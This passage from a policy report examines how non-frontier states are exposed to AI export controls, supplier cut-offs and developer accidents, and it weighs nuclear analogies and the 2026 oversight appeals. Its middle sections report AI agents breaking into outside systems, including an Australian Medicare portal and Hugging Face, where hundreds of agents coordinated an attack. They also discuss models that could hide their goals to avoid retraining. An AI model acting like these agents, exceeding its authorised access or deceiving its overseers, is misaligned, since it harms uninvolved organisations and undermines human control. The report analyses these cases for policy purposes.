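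At the G7 summit that month, leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected allies use advanced American models, especially for cyber security. Lutnick's letter of 26 June, quoted by Fortune (2026), used the same phrase in allowing the release of Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", all of which were American.

A trusted-partner scheme would help the states it admitted. Japan's banks and Poland's response team would know in advance which models they could use, and might get them sooner. But the holder would choose the partners, and members would be nearly as exposed to a sudden order as they were in June unless the holder gave up the right to suspend them. Chatham House expects the idea to increase fears of a security gap between countries with and without access. That gap would matter most to poor, poorly defended states, which are unlikely to be among the first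 members.

NATO had scheduled its summit in Ankara for 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended, so Washington did not have to meet its allies there while its order was shutting them out. The allies would have had little basis in the alliance's founding treaty for objecting, because it commits members to help one another against an armed attack but does not oblige them to keep supplying software.

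### Starlink, Planet Labs and the data centres in the Gulf

Companies and hostile states can also interrupt a service, as three cases described by Gupta show.

In 2022 Ukraine sent sea drones loaded with explosives towards Russian warships off Crimea. The drones used Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, but lost their connection on the way and washed ashore. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had decided not to activate the service in that area. He didn't need a government order to do this, and Ukraine could not compel him to change his mind. Musk refused to extend a service rather than cutting off a paying customer, but the effect on the operation was the same.

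During the 2026 war, the American satellite imagery company Planet Labs announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the surrounding area indefinitely. It would release some case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. The company was agreeing to a White House request, as with GPT-5.6. The customers affected could include governments near the fighting that wanted to see for themselves what a strike had hit. A rich state can buy images from a European company or launch its own satellite, so its reliance on Planet Labs is closer to ordinary trade.

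Iranian drones also hit Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta calls these the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. The American-owned data centres served customers with many political loyalties. No supplier had decided to cut off service, and a promise of access from Washington or Amazon would not have prevented the damage. Customers with copies of their data and software in another country could presumably recover fairly quickly. A state that had insisted on keeping all its data and software at home, a common demand in debates about digital independence, would have had more trouble.

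The cases also show why a state gains less control than it might expect from having data centres on its own soil. The Commerce Department's controls covered exports, transfers within other countries, and "deemed exports", or giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) makes the general point that a government with legal power over a developer also controls that developer's models, even on computers abroad. Beijing has similar power over Chinese developers. This control does not extend to models whose weights have been published.

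### Which of Carnegie's four worlds a limit leads to

The June interruption was short, and affected users had other models of nearly the same quality. Whether a later interruption would be as mild depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and two co-authors base their advice to middle powers on how fast the frontier advances and on the "frontier premium", meaning how much better the leading models are than open models and other cheap substitutes.

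The Carnegie analysis combines fast or slow progress with a large or small premium to get four worlds. Chokepoint World has fast progress and a large premium. Judging by their names, Tiered Access has slow progress and a large premium, Transform or Die has fast progress and a small premium, and Adopt for Advantage has slow progress and a small premium. The analysis acknowledges that the two variables influence each other and that the world could move from one combination to another.

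In the Chokepoint World scenario, one company or a small group builds systems that others cannot copy. Huge amounts of computing power bring large gains in ability, developers learn to block distillation, and American export controls keep the best chips from China. The US government then has a reason to restrict access and the means to do so. Allied agencies may get some access to the most powerful systems, but the public would get very little.

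Limiting frontier AI to a club would bring much of this about deliberately. Guarding weights and banning strong open models both raise the frontier premium without slowing the club's members. A state outside the club would therefore end up in Tiered Access if progress was slow and in Chokepoint World if it was fast.

A ceiling on frontier capabilities slows the leading developers, and open models get closer to them as algorithms improve. A state without frontier AI would therefore probably drift towards Adopt for Advantage, where losing a supplier does the least harm. An access restriction doesn't reduce the advantage of frontier models over open ones, and the excluded state has to do without that advantage.

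Dependence on a foreign government's models creates a problem for the argument that limiting frontier AI to a few developers protects states without it. A hostile neighbour and a state that has lost its supplier fall back on the same open models. If the limit keeps those models two years behind the frontier, it delays the neighbour by two years, but it also sets the state back two years whenever the foreign government withdraws access. If open models stay four to seven months behind, the state can cope fairly easily with losing its supplier, but the limit does little to hold back the neighbour. The state gets the protection without the risk of losing access only if the foreign government promises access and keeps its promise.

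### What a dependent state can do

The simplest response is to move closer to one holder of frontier AI. Chatham House gives the example of the United Arab Emirates, which invests heavily in American AI and gets advanced technology in return. Alignment offers stability and speed, and it may be the most rational choice for a state that faces serious security threats or has little technical capacity. But the junior partner has fewer options if the superpower's priorities change, and it may have to adopt rules it dislikes.

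The June 2026 directive counts against the promise of stability. It covered every foreign national, even though Gulf funds had put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. Alignment may also rule out a second supplier. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and three weeks later signed up as a founding member of China's rival cooperation organisation. Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them* quotes the US State Department as ruling out trusted status for countries that take a substantial part in a competing project. Although Kazakhstan can offer both sides minerals and cheap electricity, a former Kazakh diplomat calls its position very precarious.

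A second response is to keep an open-weight model ready. The state runs it on its own computers, where nobody abroad can stop it, alter it or read what passes through it. Its value depends on how long the interruption lasts and how quickly the state can switch:

loss = weeks without any service + (share of the value that the replacement lacks × weeks spent using the replacement)

Suppose a frontier model is worth 1 unit a week to a state, and an open model is worth 10% less. One state has rehearsed switching to the open model and needs 2 weeks to do it, while another has not rehearsed and needs 26. If a foreign government cuts both off from the frontier model for a year, and neither gets any value from AI while it switches, the first state loses 7 units and the second loses 28.6. If limiting frontier AI to a few developers has also held back open models, so that the replacement is worth only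 half as much as the frontier model, the losses rise to 27 and 39 units.

| Time needed to switch | Loss with a 10% gap | Loss with a 50% gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 7 | 27 |
| 26 weeks | 28.6 | 39 |

In this invented example, a club limit almost quadruples the prepared state's loss, which shows how such a limit can undo careful preparation. The example also shows why June was a poor test. In an 18-day interruption, the prepared state would lose about 2.1 units and the unprepared one about 2.6, so a government could easily conclude that a fallback is not worth the trouble.

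If Beijing stopped Chinese developers from publishing their models, a state that had downloaded one as a fallback would keep its copy, but that copy would slowly fall behind newer models. The state also needs chips and people to run the model, and many poor states have neither.

Open-weight models may give a state some bargaining power even if it never switches to them. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* argues that a group of middle powers could get better terms by threatening to move to open-weight models if Washington restricted access. That threat is more credible from India, France and Japan together than from any one of them alone.

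States that make something the AI industry needs can bargain more directly. Winter-Levy argues that leverage over the supply chain is useful in almost every future, and most useful in the futures that are worst for middle powers. Taiwan is the obvious example, but it began investing in semiconductors in the early 1980s, and few governments can wait that long. Such leverage is also slow to take effect. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chip-making machines, those already in factories would keep working for some time, whereas whoever controls an AI model can switch it off in an afternoon. Japan is a G7 member with an important place in the chip industry, yet it apparently could expect no exemption in June. This does not prove that leverage is useless, since no ally is publicly known to have tried using it.

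The most ambitious response is for allied states to build a frontier model together. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club* proposes that the EU lead a group including Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. It notes that the United States and China released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while the rest of the world released 13. The members would share costs and look for cheaper research directions, such as AI that learns from the physical world. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) agrees that no middle power can match the United States or China on its own.

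Anton Leicht estimates that a joint frontier model would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, or $125 billion a year. The economies on that list, with the whole EU, together produce more than $30 trillion a year, so the model would cost about 0.4% of their output. That is a lot for a project that might fail, but it is within what rich countries spend on defence. Money is probably a smaller obstacle than getting the roughly 3 million advanced chips, which Washington could refuse to sell. Europe did not need US permission to break the US airliner monopoly with Airbus, which the Hindustan Times article holds up as a model.

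A joint model could also leave some members dependent on others. If the computers were in France and the company were French, Portugal and New Zealand would still rely on a foreign supplier that could withdraw the service. The members could write shared control into the founding agreement or give each member a copy of the weights. Giving every member a copy would protect them best against a cut-off, but it would also give thieves many more places to steal the model from, which the club limits discussed here are meant to prevent.

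### Does the supplier need its customers?

Forethought, a research organisation, is more optimistic. A model creates value only when combined with things such as workers, factories and customers, most of which are outside the United States. A large part of AI's economic gains should therefore go to people in other countries, and an American company that cut them off would lose income. Forethought advises middle powers to increase this mutual interest. They could host secure data centres in return for guaranteed access, use frontier AI widely so that losing their business would hurt the developer, and buy shares in AI companies.

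Events in June offer some support for this. Anthropic complied with the order but called it a misunderstanding and negotiated to end it, and OpenAI publicly opposed making its own limits permanent. More than 100 cyber security specialists urged Washington to lift the ban, arguing that it weakened defenders. The order lasted 18 days. Commercial pressure probably helped to shorten it, though the formal reason for lifting it was that Anthropic had improved its safeguards and made promises.

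But the argument applies to the company's interests much more than to the government's. Washington issued the order even though it interrupted a leading American company's sales and, in practice, cut off Americans' access to the models too. A government that believes a model could help its enemies will accept commercial losses that no company would choose for itself. On the day the controls ended, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the abilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons.

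Forethought's advice about data centres also looks riskier after the Iranian strikes. Hosting American AI infrastructure gives Washington a reason to protect a Gulf state, but it also gives Iran a reason to attack that state.

Interdependence protects large customers better than small ones. American developers would lose a great deal of money if the whole European Union were cut off, which gives the EU bargaining power, but they would lose very little if Kenya were. Kenya gains some protection when the US government restricts all foreigners at once, because the Europeans will then push to end the restriction. Other states would have no strong reason to object to a ban on Kenya alone. Trusted-partner schemes make that situation more likely, because richer allies that have secured their own access have less reason to complain about the states left outside.

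## Harm caused by the frontier developers' own systems

The nuclear argument concerns what governments do on purpose, such as building a bomb, threatening a neighbour or withholding help. None of its four premises covers an accident at a frontier developer that harms people in another country. Several such accidents happened in 2026 while developers were training and testing AI agents, models that carry out a task over many steps by visiting websites and running programs. Some agents broke into the computers of organisations that had nothing to do with the tests. A state can suffer this kind of harm even if its neighbours are friendly and it buys no foreign AI.

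### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI set an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent lacked the safeguards the company normally builds into its public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal that Services Australia runs for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. This sequence comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages the government tabled in parliament. Accounts that date these events to 18 June are probably using American time.

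The direct harm was small. Richard Marles, the defence minister, said the portal held aggregate statistics and no medical histories or bank details, and OpenAI said it had found no sign that its models had opened patient records. OpenAI's first notice said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials (passwords or access keys), but according to *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the company later said its models had retrieved some. Reports of how many government sites the agents entered range from three to at least five.

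The Australian public learned of the breach three months after it happened, and OpenAI caused most of the delay. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company waited another 29 days before emailing Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and national cyber security officials heard nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September and said investigators would also ask why the government's systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

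Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He called the company's response "not good enough" and said it had learned to inform people early, even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Asked why nobody had called a minister, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. He told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitored models in training in real time, was rechecking tests back to November 2025, and would support compulsory reporting. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* adds that the new alarms had let the company warn New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, the week before the hearing. That was much faster than its earlier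 response, though the break-ins had apparently continued.

*Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review and promised a regulator with powers to fine developers. Marles said the review had found Australia's cyber defences strong. But the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, according to *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (Information Age, 2026). A poor state without a response team would probably have to rely entirely on the developer to tell it about a breach, and might have nobody to read the message.

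### Break-ins at other organisations

OpenAI found the Australian breach because of a bigger one in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that about 1,200 agents were exchanging messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to Information Age, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of possible incidents by the October hearing.

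Anthropic, Google and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their own models in 2026. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) traces Anthropic's cases to badly configured tests that began in April. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May, according to *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* (bzh.life, in Ukrainian). The article calls the Gemini break-in the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's dates seem to contradict that.

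Ordinary mistakes can cause this kind of harm. In an explanation that the programmer Simon Willison quoted in August, one developer said that testers had invented a company for its model to attack, and the company's name happened to match a real web address. Someone had also mistakenly left the test connected to the internet, so the model attacked the real site. Willison (2026) notes that this developer's account and Anthropic's both mention the security company Irregular, which hosted this kind of test for both.

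These cases are good evidence that such accidents happen at leading developers, but poor evidence of how often, because outsiders know mainly about the ones that developers looked for and chose to disclose. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a German wiki only after Reuters reported it. According to Fortune, unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the takeover for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone and argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. That is reassuring, but nobody outside the company has published a check of that finding.

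### Which limits would prevent these accidents

Access restrictions would not have prevented the Medicare break-in, because OpenAI had not released the model. If a government delays a release, the developer may work with the model internally for longer, without the safeguards of the public version. The delay also gives the developer more time to find problems.

A club limit leaves the work with the companies where these accidents happened, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta would all be obvious members. It might still reduce the number of accidents by reducing the number of developers. If each of n developers has the same independent chance p of a serious accident in a year, then:

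chance of at least one accident = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If ten developers each had an independent 2% chance of causing harm (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is about 18%. With five developers, it falls to about 10%. But the remaining five may take over the customers, chips and staff of those that closed and run twice as many tests. If that doubles each developer's chance to 4%, the overall chance returns to about 18%. Closing some developers therefore helps only if some of their work also ends, or if the remaining developers are more careful.

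Frontier developers might be more careful if there were fewer of them. Inspectors could station staff at five companies more easily than at ten, and a developer that fears fewer rivals has less reason to rush its tests. Inspectors would need access to records as well as buildings, since OpenAI discovered the Australian breach only by searching old runs. They would also need to be required to warn foreign victims, because Belfield's scheme gives most of the supervision to the states that host the developers, and an American inspector who found a breach in Kenya might not think of telling the Kenyan government.

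A ceiling reduces the danger at its source by stopping developers from training more capable agents. A state would benefit without belonging to any group, having a good response team or keeping a capability from its neighbours. Australia, Kenya and the United States would all face fewer capable agents acting outside their developers' control. But today's models would stay in use, and they are capable enough to repeat the Medicare breach, which Kwon told the inquiry was "not super sophisticated". A ceiling agreed now would mostly keep such accidents from becoming more damaging. Better-sealed tests would do more to prevent the accidents that today's models can cause, and they would cost much less.

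### Loss of human control

Some researchers fear a larger accident, in which people can no longer correct or switch off a very capable AI system. Developers train models by rewarding behaviour they can check, so a model may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour during training and different behaviour afterwards. If the model can also plan far ahead, it may hide the difference to avoid being retrained. It might also try to gain money and computers, which help with almost any goal. If a sufficiently capable system succeeded, nobody could undo the mistake.

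Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, take this seriously. In May 2023 they and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Scher and colleagues designed their compute cap chiefly to prevent this outcome. Some governments share part of the concern. Australia joined more than 20 countries in calling for AI to stay under human control, but the United States and China have not signed the call, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*.

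Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has dismissed the fear for years. He compares it to asking engineers in 1930 how they would make a jet engine safe, before anyone had built one. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They expect organisations to hand power to AI slowly and to keep safeguards such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes.

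Surveys do not settle the disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) asked researchers how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 10%. Other researchers were asked the same question about AI advances in general, and their median was 5%. The second question includes the risk in the first, so its answer should be at least as high, and the wording evidently affected the answers considerably.

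The break-ins of 2026 offer some evidence for both sides. At Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to be isolated cooperated on an attack that nobody had ordered, which is close to what the worried researchers had predicted. But METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them, and as far as is publicly known, no developer lost the ability to shut its agents down. An unnoticed internet connection is also the sort of mistake that Narayanan and Kapoor think ordinary engineering can fix. I think the break-ins are stronger evidence that developers supervise their agents poorly than that the agents would resist supervision.

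For a non-frontier state, the argument for a ceiling depends on how large the risk is and how soon it arrives. Suppose State A, in the invented example, counts a permanent loss of human control as 500 units of harm and loses 2 units a year in defence and income under a ceiling. The ceiling is then worthwhile on this ground alone if it lowers the yearly chance of losing control by at least 0.4 percentage points. A 10% risk spread evenly over 20 years is 0.5 points a year, so a ceiling that removed nearly all of it would be worthwhile. Spread over 50 years, the same risk is only 0.2 points a year, which is too little to justify the ceiling on this ground. Someone who agrees with LeCun would put the yearly risk far lower still.

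If developers resume after five years knowing no more about controlling such systems, a temporary ceiling will have postponed the danger without reducing it. But a state without a frontier developer has no say in how careful the developers are, and a disaster of this kind would reach it as surely as it would reach the states that have one. The usual objection that limits favour the strong has little force here, provided that the limit binds the strong too.

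### Fallout from nuclear tests

In this report's view, the open-air tests carried out by nuclear states are a closer parallel to these accidents than the spread of the bomb is. In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as its designers had predicted. Although nobody had attacked Japan or the Marshall Islands, radioactive ash fell on Marshall Islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died that September. Within weeks of the test, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing, long before India had a bomb.

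The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in August 1963. It banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground as long as no radioactive debris left the testing state's territory. More than 100 states joined. Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it applied the same rule to every party, and a state gained cleaner air whether or not it had weapons or allies.

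France and China stayed out because they were still developing their weapons and needed the tests. France tested in the air over its Polynesian islands from 1966. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states. In June the judges voted eight to six for an interim order that France should avoid tests that dropped fallout on the two countries' territory. France denied that the court had jurisdiction, refused to appear and tested again that summer, while New Zealand sent frigates to the test zone in protest. In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground. That December the court held, by nine votes to six, that this promise bound France and left nothing to rule on, so it never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

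Latecomers to frontier AI would probably object to a ceiling on it for the same reason France and China objected to the test ban. The French case suggests that a smaller state can sometimes embarrass a state that has the technology into changing its practices, even without a court judgment, though France stopped only its atmospheric tests and continued testing underground until 1996.

The comparison with atmospheric nuclear testing fails in several ways. Australian scientists could measure fallout themselves and trace it to a particular explosion, whereas the Australian government learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI. Every atmospheric test released some fallout, while most training runs harm nobody outside the company, so there is less reason to ban the whole activity. The test ban limited fallout but not weapons development, which continued underground. The equivalent for AI would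 be a rule that agents must stay inside sealed tests. Such a rule would work well against the break-ins but poorly against loss of control, where the fear is that an AI could escape any sealed test.

The legal position is also different, because France ran its own tests and OpenAI is a private company. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal did hold Canada responsible for fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia that had damaged land in Washington State, but Canada had agreed to the arbitration. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s, after Nicaragua sued it, so Australia could probably not bring a similar case against it over an American developer without its consent.

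## What these states ask for, and the terms that would make a limit protect them

Australia probably cannot sue the United States over an American developer's accident, but it can ask for rules before another happens. In September 2026 its prime minister signed an appeal by Finland and Norway for control of frontier AI. Two more appeals followed that autumn, one from a summit in Paris and one from Barbados.

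### Three appeals in nine weeks

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint call on 21 September with leaders from 18 other states and the European Commission. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories want developers to test every model before release and let qualified outsiders evaluate it. They want governments to share reports of serious incidents and give every region access to expertise and trusted testing. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when models cross certain capability levels. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*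 (2026).

The signatories have not set those levels, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, or said what the assembled states would do next. An agreement among the states to stop training would create a ceiling, but for now the appeal is for oversight. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign at the launch. By 20 November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Global Issues.

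Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the US treasury secretary also took part in President Emmanuel Macron's summit on 9 November. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the resulting Paris Call included a promise by governments, developers and researchers of a common method for evaluating models, with special attention to hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. Developers promised to disclose known risks, admit independent evaluators and build ways to shut their systems down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders.

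The Paris Call is voluntary. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026) lists its first signatories, six states and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, and neither did Google or Meta, whose models had also broken into outside systems that year. Seventeen states and ten developers had signed by 20 November, and three days later Macron counted 18 national leaders and 11 AI leaders. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a technology law specialist at the University of Ottawa, agreed with everything in the statement but said it would never work without regulators to follow it up, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

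Poorer states' concerns were more prominent at the summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November. António Guterres asked UN members to agree within a year on a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight of advanced models. His envoy Amandeep Singh Gill had explained that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

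Guterres wants a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building with initial pledges of about $3 billion, but Berliner Zeitung reports that the hosts' declaration names no donors. If 130 developing countries shared the money equally, each would get about $23 million. That could pay for a response team and for people to test models in local languages, where many models perform worse and can be less safe. It could not pay for a frontier model, since the whole fund is 0.6% of what Leicht estimates a joint one would cost.

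| Appeal | Main requests | Type | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland and Norway | Testing, shared incident reports, an international institution | Oversight, possibly leading to a ceiling | United States, China, Britain and France at launch |
| Paris | Common evaluations, early warnings, clearer liability | Oversight | United States, China, Google and Meta at launch |
| Bridgetown | A common risk framework, money and computing power | Oversight and access | No known commitment from Washington or Beijing |

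Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted more than this. In an interview at the summit, she agreed that a frontier developer should pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank. She also agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to shut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale" (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, 2026).

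A switch of this kind would work for systems that Barbados buys. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* explains that the simplest method is to disconnect the user from the data centre. But the switch would not stop an agent in an American data centre from attacking a Barbadian bank. To stop that, Mottley's government would need the developer or the US government to act on its request immediately, and neither has promised to.

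### What the signatures reveal

Ireland signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal 65 years after the General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution against the spread of nuclear weapons. That resolution limited who could acquire the bomb but left existing arsenals alone, so the superpowers could support it without giving up much. The 2026 signatories are making a harder request, because they ask the countries that already have frontier AI to accept tests and possibly inspections, rather than asking others to stay out. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump told the General Assembly the same week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

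A government gives up almost nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of what it would give up to get what it asks for. The United Arab Emirates signed while investing heavily in American AI. Canada is spending $150 million on Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI, but $1.6 billion on Cohere, a Canadian developer. Governments seem to want both safer foreign models and some AI of their own, and these goals are compatible as long as oversight does not become a ban on new developers.

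The signatories are also an uneven sample. At the launch, 11 of the 20 states were European, two were African and none was Latin American or Caribbean. Ukraine, South Korea and India, which have more reason than most to fear a neighbour, were not among them. Interest elsewhere is rising quickly. In September, 135 countries mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches, up from about 50 a year earlier, Gill told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*. But according to Guterres, 111 of the countries at a UN meeting on AI in July had never taken part in any discussion of the subject, so many governments may not yet have settled views.

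Still, none of the three appeals asks for a club limit. Governments may hesitate to say publicly that a neighbour should not have a technology, or to ask for second-class status for themselves, though Ireland and its supporters did not hesitate over nuclear weapons. The Finnish and Norwegian text mentions AI systems that escaped test safeguards and entered real computer networks, but not hostile neighbours. This suggests that many governments currently worry more about what happens inside the developers than about who else might become one.

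### Promises not to attack or coerce

None of the appeals includes a promise by a holder to leave other states alone, and the Bridgetown discussions excluded military uses. States without nuclear weapons did ask for such promises, called negative security assurances, in which a stronger state promises not to attack a weaker one. In a positive assurance, the stronger state promises to help the weaker one if it is attacked.

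The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 255 in June 1968, less than two weeks before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. It welcomed statements by the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain that they would seek immediate Council action to help any treaty member attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. But each of the three could veto that action, even if it was the attacker. India, Pakistan, Brazil, Algeria and France abstained.

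Non-nuclear states kept asking for stronger assurances. In April 1995, a month before the treaty's members agreed to make it permanent, the Council adopted Resolution 984, which took note of statements by all five recognised nuclear states. China promised unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against states that lacked them. The other four limited their promise to non-nuclear members of the treaty and made an exception for any that attacked them or their allies in association with a nuclear power. The resolution also covered humanitarian help for victims of a nuclear attack and compensation from the aggressor.

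A nuclear-weapon-free zone can give its members a firmer promise. They ban the weapons from their region, and a protocol to their treaty commits the five recognized nuclear states, if they ratify it, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against them. All five ratified the protocol for Latin America and the Caribbean, which protects Barbados. The United States signed the protocols for the South Pacific, Africa and Central Asia but has not ratified them. For more than 25 years after the Southeast Asian treaty took effect in 1997, none of the five signed its protocol, partly because the zone includes waters their ships and submarines pass through. So the nuclear states have been more willing to make this promise where it does not restrict their forces.

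Ukraine received more specific promises. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic warheads remained in Ukraine, though Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine agreed to send them to Russia and join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised to consult if a question arose about these commitments, and to ask the Security Council to help if Ukraine faced nuclear aggression. American negotiators chose the word "assurances" because "guarantees" might have implied a duty to defend Ukraine like a NATO ally.

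Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Ukraine asked for the consultations promised in the memorandum, and American and British ministers met its foreign minister in Paris, but Russia's foreign minister, who was in the city, did not attend. Russian officials argued that Russia had promised only not to use nuclear weapons, although the memorandum also rules out other force. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution on Crimea, and another on its full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain later sent Ukraine large quantities of weapons, though the memorandum did not require it.

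The promise about economic coercion was harder to apply. Belarus, which had received a similar memorandum, complained in 2013 that American sanctions broke it. The US embassy in Minsk replied that the memorandum was not legally binding and that the sanctions were consistent with it. The two governments had no agreed way to settle whether sanctions over human rights counted as coercion.

A government is more likely to keep a promise of restraint if breaking it would cost more than it gained:

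chance that others identify the breach × penalty > gain from the breach

Everyone could see Russian forces in Crimea, so the promise failed because Moscow considered the gain worth the penalty. With AI, other states would also be less likely to identify a breach. Suppose a holder would gain 10 units by coercing a small state, and other states would impose a penalty of 30 if they identified the breach. If they were certain to identify it, the promise would probably hold. If they had a one-in-four chance, the expected penalty would be 7.5, less than the gain, and the promise would probably fail.

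Governments can take a long time to assign blame for a cyber attack. The United States and Britain took more than seven months to publicly accuse Russia's military of releasing NotPetya, a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in June 2017. Russia denies responsibility. Withdrawing a model creates a different problem, because everyone can see the interruption but not the motive. In June 2026 Washington cited national security and gave Anthropic no details. If a supplier made a model slightly worse for one country, users there might not notice.

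No holder has publicly offered other states such a promise for AI. The nearest equivalent is a voluntary UN norm from 2015 against damaging another state's critical infrastructure by cyber means, which applies whatever tools the attacker uses. A promise about AI would be easier to enforce if it covered conduct that outsiders can check. For example, a holder could agree to give written reasons for any suspension and let an independent panel review them within days. Other customers could commit in advance to cutting their purchases if the panel found coercion. They might not keep their word, but they would not have to argue first about what had happened.

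### Guaranteed access

Reactor operators can lose their fuel supply much as a hospital can lose access to a rented AI model. The International Atomic Energy Agency therefore owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, enough to run a large power reactor for about three years. An eligible state can buy from it if political events interrupt its normal supply. Donors, including the United States, the European Union, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, provided about $150 million. A supplier cannot cut off the reserve because the agency already has the fuel.

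An equivalent for AI would be a copy of a strong model on computers that an international body controls, perhaps in the regional chip pools proposed at Bridgetown. A year-old copy would still handle most civilian work. But the developer would worry about theft, and its government would have to give up the power to switch the copy off. No developer or government has offered this.

According to *What Anthropic’s model shutdown means for AI law and contracts* (Solicitors Journal, 2026), the G7 has discussed a scheme for trusted partners, and the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act aims to stop foreign states from deciding whether Europe has access to strategically important AI. The article advises lawyers to reconsider contract clauses on export controls and suspension. Better clauses might get a customer its money back, but they cannot exempt an American company from a US government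 order.

Richer states would probably get guarantees first. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and some American companies sold deliberately weakened products abroad. Atlantic Council's *When the plug gets pulled* reports that the EU won relief from these restrictions for its members first, and that African states benefited later from a settlement they had not shaped. Poor states would do better with a guarantee open to any country that meets published conditions, as the fuel reserve is.

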